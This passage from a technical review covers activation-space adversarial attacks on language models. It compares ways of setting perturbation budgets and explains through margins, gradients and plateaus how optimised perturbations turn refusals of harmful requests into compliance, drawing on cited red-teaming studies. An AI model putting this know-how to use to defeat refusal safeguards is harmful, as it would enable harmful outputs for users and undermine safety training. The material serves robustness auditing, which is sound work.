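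Absolute radii remain common in training. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, use latent adversarial training to stop language models from disclosing private data. They limit the perturbation to a ball of radius ε at a chosen layer and tune their hyperparameters with an extensive grid search. Such a search can find settings that work for one model, but they are hard to carry over to another because the search doesn't show how large the perturbation is relative to the model's activations.

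The number of perturbed tokens also matters when comparing rows. Zhang and colleagues' cap of 55% is about nine times Jiang and colleagues' 6%, but it applies to a single token, while the 6% applies to every token of the prompt. In a 100-token prompt, perturbations of 0.06N on every token have a total L2 length of 0.6N, slightly more than the 0.55N allowed on the single token.

### Matching budgets across layers and models

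To compare layers, an auditor can set a separate perturbation limit for each one. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) set such limits for image classifiers in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*. They perturb several layers at once and require ‖δ_l‖₂ ≤ ε_l at each layer l.

Kireev and colleagues start from a perceptual distance between images, which is a sum of squared differences between the images' activations, with a separate weight for each layer. Earlier researchers had fitted those weights to human judgements of which images look alike. Kireev and colleagues couldn't convert the weights into limits, partly because they were also training the network that measured the distance, so they chose the limits, ε_l, themselves.

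Nobody can collect such judgements for a language model's hidden states, but the limits can be based on activation lengths instead. Setting ε_l = rN_l gives every layer the same relative budget. In the example above, activations have length 10 after layer 2 and 40 after layer 32, so a 6% budget allows perturbations of length 0.6 and 2.4 respectively.

If the attack perturbs m layers at once, separate limits allow the full fraction at each. A joint limit would instead require

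(‖δ₁‖₂ / N₁)² + … + (‖δ_m‖₂ / N_m)² ≤ r²,

and let the attacker decide where to spend it. With four layers and r = 0.06, an even split gives 3% per layer. A joint limit makes attacks on one layer and on several easier to compare, because adding layers no longer enlarges the total budget.

Zhang and colleagues' edit is a learned vector multiplied by a strength α. They note that a single value of α can't suit every model, because the vectors and activations differ in length and the models differ in sensitivity. For each of the two smaller models, they tried a fixed set of strengths and discarded any that exceeded the 55% cap or raised the average negative log-probability of recorded safe reasoning by more than 2.5%. From the rest, they chose the strength that best separated safe from unsafe reasoning. This gave α = 8 for the 1.5B model and α = 12 for the 7B model, compared with α = 1 for the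 8B model. The cap kept the edits in a comparable range despite the twelvefold difference in α, but it is only an upper limit, so the edits may still have been different fractions of activation size in the three models.

### Equal fractions can have very different effects

Perturbations of the same relative size can have different effects, because a model's response also depends on their direction. Zhang and colleagues tested this by applying two vectors of length 11.2 at the same token of the same model, so their relative sizes were identical. The vector trained for that token raised the share of safe outputs by 49 percentage points, while the one trained for the next token lowered it by 1 point.

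The effect also depends on which token is perturbed. Applied at each of the first nine reasoning tokens in turn, with its length fixed, the better vector produced a gain of 55 points at the second token but only 8 at the first and at the seventh. Its length as a fraction of the activation's will have varied somewhat, since activations at different tokens aren't equally long, but that seems unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference.

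A follow-up experiment suggests a better explanation. In 94% of the pairs checked, the edit changed the next token, always from "I" to "the". Substituting that token without editing the activations produced about 98% of the gain. Editing the activations while forcing the original next token produced almost none. The edit worked because it changed which of two nearly tied words the model chose early in its reasoning, and a perturbation of the same relative size does little where no words are nearly tied.

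The effect of a perturbation also depends on the layer. Jiang and colleagues pushed activations towards harmful compliance by 6% of the mean activation length at each layer they tested. In their altered Gemma model, compliance rose from 0% to 96% at layer 13 and stayed near zero at the others. This is an extreme case because they had trained the model to be vulnerable at layer 13. But layers can be expected to differ in other models too, because an early perturbation passes through more layers, which can amplify or cancel it, while the residual stream keeps growing. In the example above, a 6% perturbation at layer 2 would be only 1.5% of the activation by layer 32 if the layers in between did not change it.

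Ordinary released models also differ in how they respond to the same fraction. Jiang and colleagues applied the 6% push to four safety-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 16 of 60 harmful requests, compared with 8 under a random push of the same length. The other three showed no statistically clear difference between the two kinds of push.

The learned multipliers in the normalisation step may account for some of this variation. They enlarge some entries and shrink others before the next part of the model receives them, so two turns of 3.4 degrees can change that part's input by very different amounts. An auditor could measure perturbations after the multipliers, which would be closer to what the next part receives. But attention and the MLP have separate multipliers in every layer, so this would not give a single number for the whole model.

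## How large is a budget next to ordinary variation between prompts?

A perturbation can be small compared with an activation and still be a large fraction of the distance between two prompts' activations, because activations at the same layer usually share a large component that hardly depends on the prompt. Only the rest of the activation distinguishes a dangerous request from a harmless one, so an attacker only has to change that part.

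Suppose activations at some layer have length 100, and two ordinary prompts typically produce activations 40 apart. A budget of 6 is 6% of the length but 15% of the distance between the two activations. If the activations were unrelated, they would be nearly perpendicular and about 141 apart, and the same budget would be about 4% of the distance.

Each activation can be written as h = μ + v, where μ is the average over prompts and v is the prompt's deviation from it. If the deviations are perpendicular to μ and to one another, the squared distance between two activations is 2‖v‖². For activations of length 100, a distance of 40 then means that v has length 28 and μ has length 96. Since μ accounts for 92% of the squared length, dividing a budget by the full length mostly compares it with a component that is the same for every prompt.

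### How far activations move when the text changes

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, measured the distance between pairs of activations drawn from about two million tokens of web text. At the input to layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the average distance was 81.59. Two of these activations can differ simply because one comes from a comma and the other from a noun. Activations at the last tokens of two chat prompts are probably closer together, since many chat formats end every message with the same token.

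Outlier activations at the first token may also inflate this average. The texts were 128 tokens long, so about one random pair in 64 included a first token. If first-token activations were 2,000 away from all others, those pairs would add about 31 to the mean.

Typing errors give a more direct comparison, because they barely change what a prompt means. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured how far such errors rotate the activations of three chat models. The activations' length R stayed about the same, so a rotation by an angle θ moves an activation a distance of about 2R sin(θ/2). The table gives these distances for Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 31 and the last token of the user's message. The last column compares them with a budget of 6% of R, which Jiang and colleagues used for their L2 attack on other models.

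| Change to the text | Turn | Distance as a share of length | 6% budget as a share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing space, ten tokens earlier | 3.4° | 6% | 101% |
| One wrong letter, ten tokens earlier | 4.7° | 8% | 73% |
| Final question mark becomes a full stop | 7.9° | 14% | 44% |
| Final question mark becomes a slash | 26.4° | 46% | 13% |
| A different prompt | 34.6° | 59% | 10% |

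At this token, a 6% perturbation moves the activation about as far as leaving out a space ten tokens earlier does, which is about a tenth of the distance between the activations for two different prompts. Gu and colleagues tested random noise with the same norm as the activation, which here would be 1.7 times the distance between prompts.

A typo has a much larger effect at the misspelled token itself. In all three models, the activation there turned by 43° to 56° on average, a change equal to 73% to 94% of the activation's length. Ten tokens later, the turn was less than 15% as large. An attack that moves the activation at each of 100 tokens by 6% of its length has a total L2 length of 60% of one activation's length, so a single typo can be the larger perturbation overall.

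A perturbation within natural variation isn't necessarily harmless, because ordinary variation can also break a refusal. David and colleagues had a language model compare 594 pairs of replies to clean and misspelled prompts. The tested models understood the misspelled prompt as the same request in 94.6% of pairs. Among the 294 pairs with malicious prompts, the misspellings turned a refusal into compliance 15 times and compliance into a refusal 12 times. Most of the switches to compliance happened when every second word was misspelled.

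### System prompts and word swaps

A system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's message, can change activations throughout a model. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 20 system prompts on 17 models, using the same 100 questions each time. They counted a layer as changed if a similarity score between its activations with and without the system prompt fell below 0.95. Across the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, persona instructions changed 50% of layers, formatting instructions 45%, instructions restricting the model to a subject area 26%, safety instructions 7%, and minimal instructions 5%.

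These percentages can't be converted into a budget. The score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), subtracts the tokens' average activation before comparing how their activations relate to one another. Adding the same vector to every token therefore leaves the score at exactly 1, however long the vector is. Safety instructions may move activations much further than a reader would infer from the 7%. The shift is detectable, since a simple classifier could use it to identify the kind of system prompt at every layer, with an average accuracy of 98%.

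At the embeddings, an auditor can compare a budget with the effect of swapping one token for another. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* for BERT-tiny, a model with 4.4 million parameters and a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. For each token, they measured the L-infinity distance to the nearest other token. The smallest distance was 0.030 and the median was 0.106. Their budgets of 0.001 to 0.002 were 3% to 7% of the smallest distance and 1% to 2% of the median.

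The budget is a larger fraction of a swap when both are measured by L2 length instead of by their largest entry. The attacker can change all 128 entries by 0.002, while two neighbouring embeddings differ by 0.106 at the entry where they differ most and by less elsewhere. If the differences follow a bell curve, a typical one is about 0.04, so the perturbation can be about 5% as long as the median swap.

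### Budgets that depend on direction

Activations vary across prompts much more in some directions than in others, which a single typical distance doesn't show. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 6 along one direction and 0.1 along another. A perturbation of length 6 is one standard deviation along the first and sixty along the second. An L2 budget of 6 permits both shifts, although ordinary text would almost never produce the second.

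The simplest correction divides each entry of δ by the standard deviation of that entry across ordinary activations:

(δ₁/σ₁)² + … + (δ_d/σ_d)² ≤ k².

This works if the wide and narrow directions line up with individual entries. If they lie at 45 degrees to two entries, each entry has a standard deviation of about 4.24. A perturbation of length 6 along either direction changes each entry by 4.24, or one standard deviation, so the correction treats both directions the same.

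The Mahalanobis limit solves this by using the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each entry varies and how each pair of entries varies together:

δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ k².

In the example, the left side is 6²/6² = 1 along the wide direction and 6²/0.1² = 3,600 along the narrow one, regardless of where the two directions point. With k = 1, the attacker can move the activation up to 6 along the wide direction but only 0.1 along the narrow one.

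Projected gradient descent works with little change. The attacker factors the covariance as Σ = LLᵀ and writes δ = Lz, which turns the limit into ‖z‖₂ ≤ k. The attacker can then apply the usual L2 steps and projection to z. This change of coordinates, called whitening, gives ordinary activations the same spread in every direction. For small perturbations, the largest gain in the attacker's objective is k√(gᵀΣg), where g is the gradient of that objective with respect to δ, so the attacker benefits most from directions in which ordinary activations already vary a lot.

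A budget k that is small next to the typical distance between two natural activations can still allow an extreme shift in one direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance between two independent natural activations averages 2d, whatever the shape of their distribution, so with d = 3,072 a typical distance is about 78. A budget of 15% of that, as in the opening example, gives k = 12. Natural activations are this far apart because they differ a little in thousands of directions, but an attacker can spend the whole budget on one direction and shift the activation twelve standard deviations along it. An auditor who wants to rule out such shifts should also cap each entry of z, for example at 2 or 3.

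A limit can also apply to the resulting activation h + δ instead of to δ. In *In-Distribution Steering*, Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) push activations along a fixed direction towards a chosen behaviour, as far as they can while keeping the result within the normal range for prompts that already show this behaviour. They set the limit at the 95th percentile of natural Mahalanobis distances, so one in twenty natural activations would exceed it. The method had a better average steering score than three alternatives on five of the six models tested.

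A limit on δ restricts how far the attacker can move an activation, even if the destination is ordinary, whereas a limit on h + δ restricts how unusual the destination can be. The second kind of limit permits a long move from one ordinary state to another, including from a typical refusal to a typical compliant answer.

### Why the per-entry version made no clear difference

Casper and colleagues tested the per-entry correction in latent adversarial training. They applied the usual limit to the perturbation, then multiplied each entry by the corresponding activation's standard deviation within the current batch, so entries that vary more could move further. They also set a minimum for the scaling so that entries with almost no variation could still move. They found no clear difference from the plain norm in image classification, text classification or text generation.

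This is weak evidence that the choice of norm doesn't matter for testing. The experiments compared models after both versions had exposed them to many perturbations in training, and did not measure how often each kind of attack succeeded at a fixed budget. They also covered a range of ε values, which can hide a difference in scale between the two norms. The correction ignores how entries vary together, so it could miss narrow directions that don't line up with individual entries.

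Casper and colleagues clipped perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed ones in all their attacks, under both norms, so the same experiments don't show how much clipping helps. If two entries always rise and fall together between −10 and 10, a clipped attack could still set one to 10 and the other to −10, a combination far from any observed activation.

### How much data the covariance needs

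The covariance matrix of a 3,072-entry activation contains about 4.7 million different numbers. If an auditor collects one activation from each of 1,000 prompts, the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 2,073 directions. The inverse Σ⁻¹ then doesn't exist, and the limit, read strictly, would forbid any movement in those directions only because the sample was too small to show variation there.

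With more samples than dimensions, the estimated covariance matrix can be inverted, but the result can still be inaccurate. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and the auditor has twice as many independent samples as dimensions. Random matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances will range from about 0.09 to 2.9. A limit based on these estimates would allow much smaller perturbations in some directions than in others, although the true variance is the same in all of them. Taking many tokens from each text helps less than the token count suggests, because the activations of neighbouring tokens are correlated.

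One remedy is to add a small constant to every variance, which keeps the inverse finite. But someone has to choose the constant, and it sets the budget in the narrowest directions, where the data are least reliable.

Vogels and colleagues instead used principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions with the most variation, because estimating the distribution in full dimension would take too many samples. This is reasonable for pushes along one fixed direction. But an optimised attack could add a perturbation of any length along the discarded directions without using up the budget, because the distance ignores movement there. An auditor who reduces the dimension this way should forbid movement in the discarded directions or limit it separately.

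Even a rough estimate of the activations' covariance can improve the random control. Lee and Heimersheim compared random directions drawn evenly from the whole space with random directions drawn to match the covariance of real activations. For perturbations of equal length, the matched directions changed GPT-2's next-token probabilities more. Directions taken from the difference between two real activations had almost the same effect as the matched ones. An evenly drawn control therefore probably makes an optimised attack look more exceptional than it is, because most of the control's length is in directions that have little effect on the model's output.

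### Limiting the change in meaning

Natural variation can be defined as the variation between paraphrases, which should keep the same meaning. *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) compared 100 questions with ten paraphrases each in Llama-2-13b-chat, using the last token's activation after layer 20. The paraphrase that led to the worst answer tended to be further from the original question than paraphrases usually were from one another. The correlation between distance and loss of quality was only 0.36, so distance is a weak guide to how much a rewording affects the answer.

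They then trained models against perturbations meant to act as paraphrases without words. Their method uses the symbol ε, but not for the length of the perturbation. It searches for the longest δ that satisfies

|J_δ − J₀| ≤ ε,

where J₀ is the model's loss on a reference answer without the perturbation and J_δ the loss with it. The loss is low when the model finds the answer likely. The length of δ thus has no fixed limit, and ε restricts how much the perturbation may change the model's fit to one particular answer. The search enforces this with a penalty that grows while the change exceeds ε, so the final perturbation can still break the limit slightly.

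The constraint is based on the idea that a paraphrase rarely changes the loss much, but a perturbation can also leave the loss unchanged while changing what the activation represents. If some direction has no effect on later layers, the search can make δ arbitrarily long along it without affecting the meaning or the loss, so the length of δ doesn't measure robustness in that case.

The constraint also doesn't suit attacks on refusals. If the reference answer to a harmful request is a refusal, keeping its loss constant rules out the change the attacker wants. An auditor would need another test of whether the perturbed request keeps its meaning, such as whether the model can still repeat or translate it.

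*SteerCheck* (2026) avoids this conflict by measuring side effects on neutral prompts. It compares steering vectors, which shift activations in a fixed direction, and scales each until it changes the model's output on neutral prompts by about the same amount. The measure is the KL divergence between the original and the steered next-token probabilities, which must lie between 0.09 and 0.11 over 16 tokens. For a small vector v with strength c, the divergence is approximately

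½c²vᵀFv,

where the matrix F describes how strongly the output responds to each direction. Like the Mahalanobis limit, this depends on direction, but the weights come from the effect on the output rather than from natural spread.

When two vectors cause the same divergence on ordinary text, a difference in their effect on harmful requests is easier to attribute to their directions. However, the method needs a vector that an auditor can apply to any prompt. If an attack optimises a separate perturbation for each token of one harmful request, there is no obvious way to apply it to a neutral prompt with different tokens.

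Researchers can also build the permitted region from paraphrases. Zhang, Huang and colleagues used sets of five paraphrases to study two of BERT-tiny's attention heads, which are parallel units within the attention part of a layer. Within an L-infinity budget of 0.002, both heads were too stable for the test to distinguish them. Within the region spanned by the paraphrases, they could guarantee that the first head kept its main focus in 43% to 57% of cases, depending on the set, compared with 0% to 57% for the second.

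Five points span at most four dimensions, so such a region gives an attacker very little freedom. It may also leave out dangerous rewordings that weren't among the five. Each corner comes from a real sentence, but the points in between are mixtures that may not correspond to any text.

### States that no text produces

A Mahalanobis limit has the same problem with mixtures. By this measure, the average of all natural activations is the most ordinary state possible, because its distance from the centre is zero. But if activations form separate clusters, say one for code and one for poetry, the average can lie in the empty space between them. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that real activations are more clustered than a normal distribution with the same covariance.

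*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) gives some evidence that a model can respond differently to real activations and realistic imitations of them. The study built artificial activations from features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler parts. Small perturbations of real activations had little effect on later layers, but small perturbations of the artificial ones had more. An auditor could therefore mistake a general sensitivity to artificial activations for a weakness in the model's refusals.

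*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost always produces activations that no prompt can reproduce exactly. A model has a finite vocabulary, so the possible prompts form a list, and each produces one activation at a given token and layer. These activations are isolated points in a continuous space, so adding a steering vector to one has zero probability of producing another exactly. Even if someone chooses the vector to match a prompt's activation at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next.

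Their experiments on three models with 0.5 billion to about one billion parameters agree with the proof. A token-by-token search over the vocabulary recovered the original prompts from unmodified activations, but it failed at the first token when the activations were steered. Even under strong steering, the nearest natural activations usually belonged to the original prompt. The search assumed a prompt of the same length, so the researchers also tested longer prompts by placing examples of harmful answers before the request. With 32 to 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct often stopped refusing, but its activations moved further away from the steered ones. Text and steering can apparently produce the same behaviour through different internal states.

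The proof doesn't help an auditor choose a budget, because it applies equally to a perturbation one millionth the length of the activation. It also doesn't rule out that a prompt could produce almost the same state, and it doesn't cover quantised models, whose low numerical precision could turn near matches into exact ones.

A counting argument partly answers whether perturbed states lie close to states that prompts can produce. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹¹ prompts of 100 tokens. In 3,072 dimensions, it takes at least 10³⁰⁷² balls of radius ε/10 to cover a ball of radius ε. Almost every state within the budget is therefore more than ε/10 away from any state a 100-token prompt can produce. But an optimised attack doesn't pick its states at random. The argument also fails for prompts longer than about 600 tokens, because there are enough of them to cover the ball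 in principle.

An attacker who can add a different vector to every token can also reach states that real prompts produce, by replacing all the activations at a layer with those of another prompt with the same number of tokens. This usually requires a budget as large as the natural distance between prompts. In late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that distance is about 59% of an activation's norm, and it may be larger at tokens where the two prompts use different words.

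## Why can a slightly larger budget turn refusal into compliance?

A model begins a refusal if that opening is even slightly more probable than the opening of a compliant reply. As the budget grows, a perturbation can steadily shrink this lead without changing a word of the output, but once the lead is gone, the whole reply changes.

### The margin and the critical budget

Let m be the margin, meaning the log-probability of the refusal's opening minus that of the compliant opening. A margin of 8 makes the refusal e⁸, or about 3,000, times as probable. Let g be the gradient of the margin at the attacked layer. A small perturbation δ changes the margin to approximately

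m + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d.

An attacker lowers the margin fastest by pushing against g. The largest drop is ε‖g‖₂ under an L2 budget and ε‖g‖₁ under an L-infinity budget, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of g. The critical budget is the ε at which this drop equals the margin:

- L2: m / ‖g‖₂
- L-infinity: m / ‖g‖₁

With m = 8 and ‖g‖₂ = 2, the critical L2 budget is 4. At a budget of 3.9, the margin is still 0.2, and a model that always picks the more probable opening refuses. At 4.1, the margin is −0.2 and the model complies. Raising the budget by 5% reverses the answer, although the first 3.9 units had already reduced the margin from 8 to 0.2.

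The change is more gradual if the model samples words according to their probabilities. If only these two openings are possible, the chance of compliance is 2% at a budget of 2, 12% at 3, 50% at 4 and 88% at 5.

The critical L-infinity budget depends on how the gradient is spread over its entries. With 4,096 entries of equal size, ‖g‖₁ is 128 and the critical budget is 0.0625. If only one entry is nonzero, ‖g‖₁ is 2 and the critical budget is 4, the same as under L2.

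*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same first-order estimate to image models. It divides each image's margin by the largest drop that the gradient predicts at the chosen budget. The result equals the estimated critical budget divided by the budget used, so a value of 1.5 means the attacker needs about 1.5 times that budget. Multiplying all of a model's output scores by a constant doesn't change this ratio, because m and g are both multiplied by the same constant.

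The critical budget can also be defined without a gradient. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) looks for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that changes a model's top prediction, either to any other token or to a chosen target. The targeted version suits refusals better, because the untargeted version would count a change from "I" to "Sorry" as a success.

An ordinary safety test shows only whether m is positive. Two models can refuse with the same margin but have very different critical budgets because one has a much larger gradient. For example, Jiang and colleagues trained altered models to favour refusal by at least 0.5 nats per token (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm) in normal use, and compliance by at least the same amount after a fixed push of 6% of the typical activation length. Meeting both targets requires the push to change the margin by at least 1 nat per token.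 Two of the three models met both targets, and the third came close.

### Why random perturbations do so little

A random vector has no reason to point against the gradient. In d dimensions, its overlap with any fixed direction is typically about 1/√d of its length, so it typically moves the margin by only

ε‖g‖₂ / √d.

For d = 4,096, a random perturbation typically shifts the margin by 1/64 as much as an optimised one of the same length. In the example, a random perturbation of length 4 typically shifts the margin by 0.125, and half of all such perturbations make refusal more likely. A random perturbation would typically need a length of 256 to shift the margin by 8. Trying many random perturbations helps only slightly, since the best of a million at length 4 would lower the margin by about 0.6.

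The gap between optimised and random perturbations can be wider when an attacker perturbs every token. Suppose the margin is equally sensitive to each of n tokens. Optimised perturbations then change the margin by nε‖g‖₂ in total, while random ones partly cancel and typically change it by √n · ε‖g‖₂ / √d. The ratio is √(nd), or 640 for 100 tokens. In practice the gradient is probably concentrated on a few tokens, which brings the ratio back towards the single-token value of 64.

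These ratios are for random vectors drawn evenly from all directions. Lee and Heimersheim found that vectors matched to the covariance of real activations have a larger effect.

The estimate is also unreliable at a length of 256, which is longer than the activation itself in many models. Gu and colleagues used noise only as long as the hidden state, yet at the most vulnerable layer the model gave harmful answers to more than 40% of prompts. For an activation of length 50 and the gradient in the example, the formula predicts that such noise would shift the margin by about 1.6. A gradient measured at the original state can't describe the effect of noise that long, because the noise erases much of that state.

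### From one prompt to a success curve

Each prompt has its own margin and gradient, and so its own critical budget. An ideal attack with budget ε succeeds on exactly the prompts whose critical budget is at most ε. A plot of success rate against budget is therefore the cumulative distribution of the critical budgets, and the curve is steeper when those budgets are more similar.

Suppose the prompts' critical budgets follow a bell curve with a mean of 4. If the standard deviation is 0.4, raising the budget from 3.5 to 4.5 lifts the success rate from 11% to 89%. With the same mean but a standard deviation of 2, the same increase lifts the rate only from 40% to 60%.

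The curve is more likely to be steep if prompts have similar margins and similar gradients. Some training methods may make margins more similar. For example, one part of Jiang and colleagues' training objective stops affecting an example once its margin reaches the target, which could leave many prompts with margins just above it. But other parts of the objective continue to act, so the margins may still differ.

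A success rate at one budget is a single point on this distribution. If two models both comply with 10% of prompts at ε = 3, one may comply with 90% at ε = 4 and the other with only 15%. A budget can't distinguish between models if they still refuse nearly every prompt, or almost none. Huang and colleagues chose the radii for their image attacks to avoid both extremes across their 42 models.

This reading assumes that the attack finds a successful perturbation whenever one exists. A real optimiser sometimes fails to find one, so the measured curve can lie below the true curve. The true curve can't fall as the budget grows, since a larger ball contains every perturbation in a smaller one.

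### How the first tokens settle the rest

A steep success-rate curve over many prompts is different from an abrupt change on one prompt. If 100 prompts have critical budgets spread evenly between 1 and 9, each prompt can flip suddenly from refusal to compliance while the overall success rate rises in a straight line.

A slightly larger budget can turn refusal into compliance on a single prompt mainly because a model writes one token at a time and continues from what it has already written. Near the critical budget, "I" and "Sure" may be almost equally probable as the first token. Their probabilities change smoothly with the budget, but the model has to write one or the other. By far the most natural continuation is a refusal after "I can't" and an answer after "Sure, here is", so a small change in one probability can change several hundred words of the response.

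Jiang and colleagues' attack relies on this. It optimises only the probability of the opening "Sure, here is", but a judge rated each altered model's full replies harmful on more than half of the prompts. An attacker who had to raise the probability of every sentence separately would probably need a much larger budget.

### Where the gradient misleads

The formula m/‖g‖₂ assumes that the margin falls at a constant rate. In a real network, the gradient changes as the perturbation grows, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

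Huang and colleagues separate two errors. The shortfall is the part of the predicted drop that a single step along the gradient fails to achieve. The drift is the extra drop that a multi-step attack achieves by changing direction. Suppose the margin is 120% of the predicted drop, so by the linear estimate the attack should fail. If the single step achieves 70% of the predicted drop and further steps add 60%, the total is 130%, and the attack succeeds.

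The two errors can also cancel, so a linear estimate may match a short attack by accident. For one image model, Huang and colleagues selected images on which a ten-step attack lowered the margin by an amount within 10% of the linear prediction. Of these images, 91.7% survived a 200-step attack when the shortfall and the drift were both small, but only 33.3% survived when both were large.

For language models, the most relevant departure from linearity is the activation plateau, a region where the output hardly responds to a perturbation. Suppose the margin is 8, and the gradient has length 0.5 for the first 3 units of the attacker's path and 10 after that. Extrapolating from the initial gradient gives a critical budget of 16. But the first 3 units lower the margin by 1.5, and another 0.65 units remove the remaining 6.5, so the true critical budget on this path is 3.65. A budget of 3 only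 lowers the margin to 6.5, while a budget 22% larger breaks the refusal.

### Plateaus in GPT-2

In an *Interim research report* on GPT-2 small, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations from early in the model towards random targets, keeping each activation's length constant. They used activations at the last token of ten-token web texts. The output probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. A budget of 6% of the activation's length allows a rotation of at most 3.4°.

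The model seems to be unusually stable around the activations it actually produces. When Heimersheim and Mendel started from random points with roughly realistic statistics, the same rotations changed the output much sooner. This comparison is better evidence of a plateau than the flat start, which would appear in any smooth model. The experiment measured KL divergence, which starts out flat because it grows with the square of a small perturbation's length.

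*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* repeated the experiment with a different measure, the L2 distance between the original and perturbed activations after the last layer. The researchers added a vector to the activation in 100 steps of length 0.5; a typical activation had a length of about 56. The distance rose slowly at first and then abruptly. They recorded the step where it rose fastest for 1,000 perturbations of each kind.

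Some perturbations pointed towards another real activation, some towards a random point with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and some towards a synthetic target made by combining features from a sparse autoencoder. The simpler synthetic targets matched only how often features are active, while the structured ones also approximated the angles between features.

| Direction of the perturbation | Average step of fastest rise | Length at that step | Share of typical activation length |
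|---|---|---|---|
| Towards a real activation | 41.1 | 20.6 | 37% |
| Towards a structured synthetic one | 43.5 | 21.7 | 39% |
| Towards a simple synthetic one | 49.6 | 24.8 | 44% |
| Towards a random point | 52.5 | 26.2 | 47% |

The standard deviations were 10 to 13 steps, so the four groups overlap considerably. Real targets were about 40 steps away on average, so the rise occurred roughly halfway to them. This is consistent with the idea that each activation sits in its own region and the output changes at the border between regions.

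The evidence for a difference between real and random directions is weaker than the evidence for the plateau. Both kinds of perturbation moved the original activation toward a target, so both partly subtracted the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim showed that this subtraction has a large effect of its own. Without it, the gap between real and covariance-matched random directions almost disappeared. Heimersheim then added a note to the earlier report saying he was less confident in its result on directions.

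Lee and Heimersheim's average curves typically show a plateau followed by a gradual, nearly linear rise. Changes in individual cases could still be abrupt, because the curves average over about two million tokens, and sudden jumps at different perturbation lengths produce a smooth average. Similarly, a success curve can be smooth when prompts have different critical budgets.

### What creates the borders

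In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the effect through GPT-2 Large. They took two texts that differed only in the last token and gradually moved an early activation from its value for the first text to its value for the second. For some pairs the output changed at a fairly constant rate, but for others it stayed close to the first text's output, switched quickly, and then stayed close to the second's.

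The plateaus became flatter and the border sharper as more layers lay between the perturbation and the measurement. To find the cause, Shinkle and Heimersheim fixed the output of one kind of component at its average over the whole path. Fixing attention changed little, but fixing the MLP blocks, which process each token separately, removed the plateaus completely. The MLP blocks' sensitivity to their input was low on the plateaus and spiked at the border.

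The gradient is small in the middle of a plateau, so m/‖g‖₂ can greatly overstate the critical budget. Unlike a single-step attack, PGD recalculates the gradient after each step, so it can use the steeper slope once it gets near the border.

Larger models may have even sharper borders between regions. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Characterizing Stable Regions in the Residual Stream of LLMs* that the regions become more distinct with further training and with model size, in models of up to seven billion parameters.

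Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found plateaus in six open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared perturbations along one meaningful direction, such as the average difference between sentences about men and women, with perturbations along an even mixture of two. If the later layers responded linearly, the angles needed to leave the plateau would trace an ellipse as the mixture changed. With x and y as the two parts of the perturbation, each divided by the amount needed on its own, the border would be x² + y² = 1. They instead fitted

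xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

and found a median p of 2.3 for meaningful directions in Gemma 2 9B, compared with about 2.0 for random ones. At p = 2.3, an even mixture of two equally effective directions has to be about 5% longer than either one alone to leave the plateau. Measured in this way, the preference for pure directions is real but small. The overall differences in sensitivity are much larger, with a factor of up to about 70 between the least and most responsive directions when they measured the change in output probabilities.

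Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this as error correction. A model that stores more features than it has dimensions needs to suppress small accidental overlaps while still responding to real features. They also consider simpler explanations, including general robustness learned in training. For an auditor, the cause matters less than whether refusals have the same kind of plateau, which none of these experiments tested. The experiments measured any change in the output, whereas an attacker needs a specific one. An attacker also chooses a direction for its effect on the output, so an optimised direction may reach a border much sooner than the directions in the table.

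### Later layers dampen an injected vector

Later layers seem to remove part of a perturbation from the residual stream. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) added vectors for concepts such as "betrayal" to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Over the later layers, the cosine similarity between the perturbed and original residual streams rose back towards 1, and the component of their difference along the injected vector shrank exponentially.

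The cosine alone would be weak evidence, because the residual stream grows with depth and a fixed vector becomes a smaller part of it. But growth can't shrink the absolute size of the injected component, so later layers must have written something in the opposite direction. If each layer removed 5% of the remaining component, 36% would be left after 20 layers.

By the time an injected vector fades, its effect may already have spread to other tokens and directions. After an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in the next layer responded in a way that identified which of five sentences had been perturbed. In a separate test with ten sentences, the model could name the perturbed one with up to 88% accuracy when the injection came early.

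The critical-budget formula already accounts for damping, because the gradient g measures how the final margin responds to a small change at the attacked layer, including the effect of all later layers. Damping helps explain why most directions have little effect, but an optimiser can choose a direction that later layers dampen less. Hahami and colleagues tested only concept vectors, not directions chosen by an optimiser.

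### How much text can one activation control?

A separate limit on an attack is how many output tokens the attacker can dictate. Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, tested this on eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The attacker could change the activations of the first a tokens, directly after the embedding layer, and tried to force an exact continuation of random tokens. Fort increased the length of the continuation until the success rate fell to 50%, and called that length t_max. It was roughly proportional to the number of attacked tokens:

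t_max = κa.

In Pythia-1.4B, attacking the activations of one token controlled about 124 output tokens. Attacking two tokens controlled 262, four controlled 511 and eight controlled 910. The constant κ varied between models, but the ratio of κ to the activation width d varied less.

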